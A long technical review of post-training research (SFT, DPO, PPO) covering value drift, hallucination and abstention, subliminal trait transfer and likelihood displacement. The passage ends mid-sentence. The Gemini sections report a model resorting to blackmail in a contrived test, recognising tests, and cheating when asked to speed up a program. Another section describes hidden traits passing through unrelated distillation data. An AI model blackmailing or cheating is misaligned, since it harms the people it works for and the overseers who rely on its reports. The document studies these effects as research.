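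A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for Olmo3-32B, an open model, to reach 72.2% on school mathematics. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of roughly 150 kilobytes took Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much larger ones added little. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes before its score levelled off. The results from LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues are therefore compatible, because a little information can bring out most of the available performance while the rest takes far more.

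A program of 545 bytes can't contain much mathematics, so most of what the task requires must already be in the weights. But something has to select a model's opinions, because pretraining text contains every side of most arguments.

### Where a model's opinions come from

Bhatia and colleagues followed this selection through training. They started from four base models, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion, and tested saved copies at regular intervals. The test had 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers call the average of these probabilities the model's value on that topic, and the change in that average over a stage of training is the drift.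 Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classification in 92% of cases. The study measures only the stance a model takes in writing and doesn't test whether the model would act on it.

The stances changed early in SFT. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach general instruction following, so the shifts were unintended.

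Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training to the SFT models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the reference model, compares average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a fixed margin. With UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference pairs, the probability of a supportive stance changed as follows:

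| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which is fair for most of the table, but SimPO caused more drift on the topic of climate change than the 0.15 that Alpaca caused on immigration during SFT. DPO's small numbers also understate the change, because it reduced neutrality by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics, and most of that went to opposition.

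The chosen and rejected answers in standard pairs take nearly the same stance, so the researchers had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the opposing answers were the chosen ones, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. Preference training can therefore change a model's values if the chosen and rejected answers express different values, and DPO does so more easily in a direction that SFT already favours.

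PPO's results are harder to explain. PPO with the new pairs left the model's support for immigration unchanged, although PPO with the standard pairs had moved it by 0.11, so the difference in values between the paired answers can't be the only factor. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its state after SFT, limits the drift. They found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty.

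A more direct test is to give a model an opinion and then try to remove it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice survey questions that most Democrats in the United States answer differently from most Republicans. They trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on mixtures of answers ranging from all Republican to all Democratic, then trained each copy again on every mixture.

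After a second round of SFT on any mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, all eleven copies agreed equally with both parties, whatever they had learned before. A balanced round of DPO left them close to where they had started. Bringing a strongly partisan copy back to the middle with DPO required data in which the opposing party's answers had a clear majority. SFT's influence on a finished model's values thus depends partly on the usual order of training. DPO generally comes after SFT and mostly preserves the values learned in SFT, whereas another round of SFT would overwrite them.

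SFT can also exaggerate the majority opinion in its data. When one party's answers made up a modest majority of the training data, the trained models sided with that party more often than its share of the data would predict. Always picking the most probable answer would produce some of this exaggeration, but the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues compared the full probabilities. Training on answers with written-out reasoning mostly removed the exaggeration, though the models still learned to lean towards the majority.

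### Gemini without the later stages

These experiments use small models and public datasets. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on commercial models. They applied only the SFT part of Gemini's recipe to the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production versions, which also go through reinforcement learning.

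The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in a moral dilemma, and how often it recognised that it was in a test;
- how often it refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it complied with harmful ones;
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program;
- how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

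The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. They warned against extending this conclusion to other model families and noted that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

The result suggests that a developer who wants to change Gemini's conduct should examine the SFT data closely. However, similar scores on these tests don't show that later training has no effect on character, since it may change things the tests don't measure. Many of the scores came from automated graders, and the researchers think many of the behaviours flagged in the user data were false alarms. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model in it had both.

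Measurements inside models suggest a larger role for preference training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. Adding such a vector to the activations strengthens the trait. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still worked on the fully trained model, so post-training seems to adjust existing traits rather than create them. But traits were suppressed mostly at the DPO stage, while SFT had uneven effects. This fits with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO can change a model when its pairs contain a clear contrast, and is a good reason to take the DeepMind warning about other families seriously.

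### Deleting examples and replacing their author

If SFT is responsible for an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from the same team, Google DeepMind researchers report that this works surprisingly badly. They investigated three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT:

- Negative emotion: its replies become distressed when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
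- Date confusion: it doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail: it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

Olmo 3, after its own SFT, shows little of this, though in the case of blackmail it may simply not be capable enough.

To find the source, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made several versions with answers from different models. One version kept the original answers from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote new answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the original ones, and the results with Kimi's and GLM's answers supported the same conclusion. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended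 little on which model answered them.

The next experiment compared deleting prompts with replacing their answers. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on those prompts alone produced date confusion, while using the original answers there and Gemini's everywhere else removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the other 9,266 barely changed it. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts on which either answer involved role-play.

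The way SFT works may explain this. After the deletion, no example shows the model how to treat a date, so its behavior depends on what it learns from thousands of other Gemini answers. A replacement answer that takes the date at face value directly trains the model not to doubt it. The same reasoning implies a drawback, because a new teacher also passes on its own traits. In these experiments, the student's scores tended to rise and fall with the teacher's, whichever teacher was used.

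The researchers had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails. Two of them concern the prompts and share a row here:

| Why a trait might survive filtering | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, which depended on the answers |
| The prompts encourage the trait, or leave the right behaviour unspecified | Unlikely for the same two traits, since the prompts stayed the same; possible for negative emotion |
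| SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what pretraining text associates with Gemini | A simple version is unlikely, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The answers carry a hidden signal unrelated to their meaning | Some evidence against, since teacher and student had different starting weights |
| Mild versions of the trait escape the filter and grow into stronger ones | Open |
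| The remaining answers together imply an assistant that would have the trait | Open |

The last explanation comes from the persona selection model, the idea that training works like an inference about what sort of assistant would have written all the examples. Date confusion rose smoothly as the researchers replaced more of the original answers, chosen at random, with Gemini's. This fits the persona selection model, but it also fits ordinary spillover from mild examples.

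For blackmail, the researchers suggest that the behaviour transfers through Gemini's readiness to role-play. This is a reasonable guess, but nearly every subset of the data they tried affected blackmail. One subset had only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the training data, all from a safety dataset and each with a refusal in at least one of its two answers. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts was enough to increase blackmail.

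The follow-up also changes what it means for SFT to "drive" Gemini's properties. If a teacher model gets a habit from reinforcement learning, SFT on the teacher's answers can pass that habit to a student, and anyone who compares only the student's training stages will attribute it to SFT. The DeepMind researchers consider this useful because a developer who has trained a good behaviour into a teacher can transfer it to later models more easily.

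### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hidden signal in the table refers to subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest with ordinary SFT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

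Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem of Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified case shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap of this change with the direction of the teacher is

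$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the data are about, but it can be tiny, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a trait will show up in behaviour. The argument also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where teacher and student have identical weights and only the instruction differs.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of that case. Number lists written under the cat instruction are, on average, more probable under that instruction than under a neutral one. Each list is therefore slight evidence for the instruction, and SFT on many lists moves the student towards behaving as if it had been given the instruction. In the paper's experiments, the strength of this evidence in a single example barely predicted the effect of one training step (correlations of 0.05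 to 0.27), but across groups of examples and 200 steps it predicted the accumulated movement well (0.77 to 0.85). Transfer was much weaker between different models than within the same model.

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile even within one model. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, but faded if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. With one size of add-on, a Qwen student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Egan and colleagues, however, produced subliminal learning on seven new tasks and regard it as a general phenomenon. Both may be right, since training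 could always push the student toward the teacher, but usually too weakly to notice.

A student model may still inherit hidden traits from a teacher with different starting weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their partisan Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. Students of teachers with opposite leanings differed in their opinions in the same direction as their teachers. This held for all three test sets and for students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The DeepMind argument against hidden signals, which relies on teacher and student having different weights, is therefore suggestive at best.

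A trait might also grow if each generation of models learns from the last. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, then repeatedly trained new copies on their predecessors' answers. With SFT, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Growth was rare and erratic. In one case, the trait grew with 24 initial examples but nearly disappeared with 26. When the models trained on generated documents instead of conversations, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

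With DPO, traits grew reliably in one arrangement, where the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each round favoured whatever distinguished the latest model's answers from the original's, including the trait. But each round also continued from the previous round's weights, whereas the SFT rounds each started from the original model. When Roe and colleagues restarted DPO from the original model each round, the growth mostly stopped. Continuous training on a model's own preferred answers is therefore a more likely cause of runaway traits than the DPO loss alone.

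## Facts, and admitting ignorance

A model should answer a factual question if it has learned the answer and admit ignorance if it hasn't. The person who writes the demonstration usually can't tell whether the model has learned it.

### The argument against imitation

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this problem widely known in a 2023 talk. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his example of a fine-tuning question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the answer, "Solo", teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned the answer in pretraining, and to answer without knowing if it didn't. A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite error, teaching the model to withhold answers it could have given.

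Leo Gao had set out an earlier version in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Suppose the demonstrator has some information $h$ that the model lacks. The closest the model can come to imitating the demonstrator's answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x)$$

This amounts to guessing $h$ and then acting as if the guess were confirmed. Suppose the demonstrator always states a person's birthplace, and the model gives one town a 30% chance and seven others 10% each. A model that imitates perfectly names the towns at those rates and never expresses doubt. If its beliefs are well calibrated, it is right 16% of the time.

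A reward can avoid both errors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), a written restatement of Schulman's argument, the suggested scheme gives a high score for a correct answer, a modest one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If those scores are 1, 0 and $-c$, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

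With $c=3$, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Nobody has to identify those questions in advance, because the model's own success rate determines which response gets more reward.

Schulman still thought demonstrations could teach a model to express uncertainty or question a premise, and reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so. Goldberg explains that the demonstrations may have to come first because a reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this sequence for some of its models, which first learn to answer "I don't know" to medical questions that the base model got wrong and then train on a three-way reward.

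Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning. This conclusion follows only if developers can't find out what a model knows before they write the demonstrations. It also depends on models learning to guess when they are trained on unfamiliar answers, but they might just learn the answers.

### What learning new facts does

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew. They asked it short factual questions under ten different prompts, sampling 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

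The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, then fell with further training. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its best and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

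A simple formula described accuracy, in percentage points, across all the datasets:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the dataset's size. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy, though by less, on types of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's view that the model was learning to answer without relying on its knowledge.

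Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the damage but explained it differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they trained Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when training included only known facts.

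If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, any unknown fact should do similar harm. To test this, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop never exceeded 4 points. Names between these extremes caused intermediate drops.

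Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject, $k$, to a vector for each answer, $u$. One training step of size $\eta$ on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, much as training a digit classifier on a 4 affects its response to a 9.

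The damage is largely avoidable. Adding a KL penalty that kept the model near an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

This is a convincing account of forgetting, but Schulman's argument doesn't quite predict forgetting. It concerns questions the model can't answer, and a model could learn to guess at those while still answering familiar questions correctly. The random identifiers also look nothing like real names, so a model might learn to guess about them without also guessing about real places.

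More direct evidence supports Schulman. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions much as their training data had responded to unfamiliar examples. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea in long answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, keeping the prompts fixed and varying only which factual claims they left in the answers. Then they asked for biographies of 500 people:

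| Share of claims in training that the base model knew | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by evidence, when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the model were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. The answers with fewer known claims also contained fewer claims overall, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of known claims, and it covers only one small model. Still, the difference in refusals is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

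### Demonstrations matched to the model

Researchers can estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers, then adapt the demonstrations to that knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried the simplest version, replacing the answers to training questions the model couldn't answer with "I don't know". The retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model was declining some questions it could have answered.

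Long answers are harder to match because one reply can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each demonstration into claims. A helper model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The method keeps a claim if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. The helper then rewrites the demonstration without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

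With this method, the share of supported claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims roughly halved. Most of the refusals were for people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about.

Training on the base model's own answers, without checking them, didn't help. The share of supported claims was 34.0%, slightly lower than with the original demonstrations. The model's own answers don't require knowledge it lacks, but they include its mistakes.

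A separate test mixes answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist. The percentages of needless refusals below follow from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report:

| Why the unanswerable questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions refused: SFT → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: SFT → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
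| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Invented noun in an ordinary question | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled in every row. The share of questions handled correctly rose by about 4 points for invented concepts and 3 for invented nouns, but fell by 2 for false premises. Much of the change therefore came from refusing more often, with only a modest improvement in distinguishing questions that should be refused from those that should be answered.

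Preference pairs can penalise needless refusals directly. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. SFT on the resulting data made the model refuse most of the questions it didn't know, but also some that it did. They then applied DPO to a model trained with SFT on half the data. The preference pairs ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones.

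DPO reduced the needless refusals. A likely reason is that it pushes hardest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly, including pairs for known questions it has started to refuse. Both methods used data matched to the model's knowledge, so the match can't explain the difference. With the best methods, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 78.96% of the test questions. That figure depends on the strict definition of "known", under which the model should refuse even a question it gets right nine times out of ten.

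It is less clear how widely this ability transfers. Cheng and colleagues report good results on other question sets, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention taught through instruction tuning transfers poorly to other domains and that further fine-tuning can weaken it.

Greater general ability doesn't seem to make models more likely to admit ignorance either. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about features added to Minecraft after the date of the documents supplied to them. Larger models answered other questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting ignorance. Some models said the new feature didn't exist. When the models had no documents to consult, letting them reason before answering made 8 of 13 significantly less likely to admit ignorance and none more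 likely.

### Preferences for factual answers

Becker and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 after each stage of its training. On the 500 biographies, it refused 9 times after SFT, 200 times after DPO and 229 times after RLVR. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. The number of supported claims also rose after DPO, although the model wrote far fewer biographies. On a broader set of topics, the share of supported claims hardly changed. Preference training can teach restraint without making answers less informative. But demonstrations can achieve something similar. The same base model reached 47.3% on the biographies after training with Recall Rewrite alone, on a different and much smaller dataset.

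Ordinary preference judgments don't necessarily favour the truth. Schulman acknowledged that people tend to approve of what sounds convincing, and that annotators may lack the information to check a claim. A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT invented more after RLHF than after SFT alone. That comparison shows that RLHF doesn't automatically make a model invent less, but it doesn't test Schulman's claim about a model's own knowledge, because it used tasks such as summarising, where the user supplies the facts.

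Developers can instead build preference pairs from factual checks. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten answers to each prompt and scores their claims with an automatic fact-checker. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they omit unsupported claims, so a model trained with DPO can learn to write much shorter answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from existing preference pairs and uses a true-or-false label on each answer to correct pairs whose preferred answer is less factual.

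In some tasks, comparing chosen answers with rejected ones adds nothing. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in computer programs without inventing code. SFT on the chosen answers alone matched ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper argues that DPO may favour any completion unlike the rejected one, even if it runs past the end of the gap. SFT on short, correct completions directly teaches the model where to stop.

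### Facts in documents and in conversations

Sometimes a developer does want a model to learn something new. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wanted Claude to know its constitution, a document describing how the model should think and behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study mainly about ethical conduct, compared two ways of teaching it. The first was synthetic document training, which used generated texts such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The second turned each document into a conversation, with a user question written by Claude and a lightly rephrased version of the document as the assistant's answer.

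For every document style tested, models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the conversational version. On open-ended questions about the model's values, training on documents was only slightly better.

Kutasov and colleagues explain the result much as Schulman might have. In pretraining, a model absorbs facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach it how to use them. If an assistant's answer contains facts the model doesn't have, the model may learn the facts, but it may also learn that the assistant makes things up on that topic. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better. The comparison doesn't test their explanation alone, because a document turned into a reply is also an unusual kind of conversation. Testing whether the conversational versions made the model invent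 more facts on unrelated topics would help show how general the habit is.

One weakness of training on documents is that a model can learn a claim even when the text marks it as untrue. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on documents explicitly labelled as fiction still learned to treat the documents' central claims as true, an effect known as negation neglect. This may be because the SFT loss raises the probability of every word in the false claim, and nothing in the loss confines that effect to labelled text, even though the label is part of the prefix.

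Models also mishandle negation in questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that they gave the same answer after a question was negated in 37–71% of cases, such as replying "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. Negation neglect is a different problem, in which models fail to learn from a negation in their training data. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on a document containing a false claim and a disclaimer will teach it to reject the claim.

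## What preference training adds, and what it teaches by accident

Preference pairs can mark an answer for the model to avoid, which demonstrations can't. But they don't determine which answers gain the probability that the rejected one loses, and sometimes a worse answer gains it. The model also learns any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences the annotators didn't notice.

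### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus the rejected answer's. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the terms in $\pi_\theta$ respond to the parameters. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

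$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, pushing the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both pushes and is larger when the model ranks the pair more wrongly. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at +2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

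The margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, not which answer is more probable. Every pair therefore starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, even if the model was already a million times more likely to write the chosen answer. So DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers the model would never have written.

### How a chosen answer can lose probability

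The chosen reply's probability often falls during training, even though every step pushes it up. This couldn't happen if each reply had its own independent score, as in the earlier example with three replies. If a small step raises the chosen reply's logit by $w$ and lowers the rejected one's by $w$, the chosen reply's log-probability changes by about $w(1-p^++p^-)$, which is never negative. Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies. The same holds for longer replies if every prefix has its own logits.

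A network computes all its logits with shared parameters, so a step on one prefix affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, restates Ren and Sutherland's formula for this effect:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training prefix $x$. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the shared parameters tie those logits to the logits at another prefix $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. With independent scores, $\mathcal{K}$ is zero unless the two prefixes are the same, and even then it doesn't connect one token's logit to another's. In a network, $\mathcal{K}$ connects logits across different prefixes and different tokens.

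Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen answers' probability likelihood displacement, and they reproduced it in a very simple setting. They gave a model a statement and asked for a one-word reply saying whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

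| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In the third row the model only switched to another spelling, which is harmless. In the other rows some of the probability went to words with a different or even opposite meaning.

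The explanation lies in how a network scores tokens. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector the network computes from the prefix. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, so the logit of any token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

Suppose each token's vector is a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by $-1-(-2)=+1$. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. This example ignores the changes training makes to the token vectors.

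For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors over the chosen answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

To test it, they sorted a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts in a pair, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, didn't predict the losses.

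Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and ranked refusals above other answers. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Those pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and this shifted probability from refusals to compliant answers.

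Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, made the models refuse more often than before training. Adding an SFT term to the loss also kept refusals from falling, but increased them less. Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary preference training, since DPO regularly improves instruction following. It does more damage to refusals because a model that doesn't refuse is likely to give the harmful answer.

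### Rejected answers the model would never write

DPO can also go wrong when the rejected answer is very improbable. After the two answers diverge, the rejected one contains prefixes that never occur in the chosen one, and DPO only lowers the probability of the rejected tokens that follow them. This is the SFT update in reverse. The logit of a token with probability $p$ falls in proportion to $1-p$, and the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. The logit of a token that is already nearly impossible therefore falls at close to the maximum rate, and the most likely token gains the most.

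Here is one such step, with step size 1, on a token that starts at 0.5%:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 90% | 95.5% |
| Second | 8% | 3.7% |
| Third | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Rejected | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The rejected token started with a probability of only 0.5%, but the most likely token gained more than five percentage points. Almost all of that gain came from the two other tokens, which training didn't target. The same change can also occur after similar prefixes in the chosen answer, because the model uses shared parameters for both.

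Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on other models' answers makes even the desired answers less likely. Displacement is the observed fall in the chosen answer's probability, and squeezing is one mechanism that can cause it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), however, treats the two terms as synonyms.

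Later work suggests that this failure is avoidable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to easy rejected answers rather than to preference training itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push once a rejected answer has become very unlikely. It also warns against judging training by the margin alone, because a large margin may only mean that the rejected answer's probability collapsed while the chosen answer's fell more slowly.

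Some decline is to be expected anyway. *MaPPO* (2025) describes an argument from a later paper by Rafailov and others. Averaged over answers $y$ sampled from the reference model,

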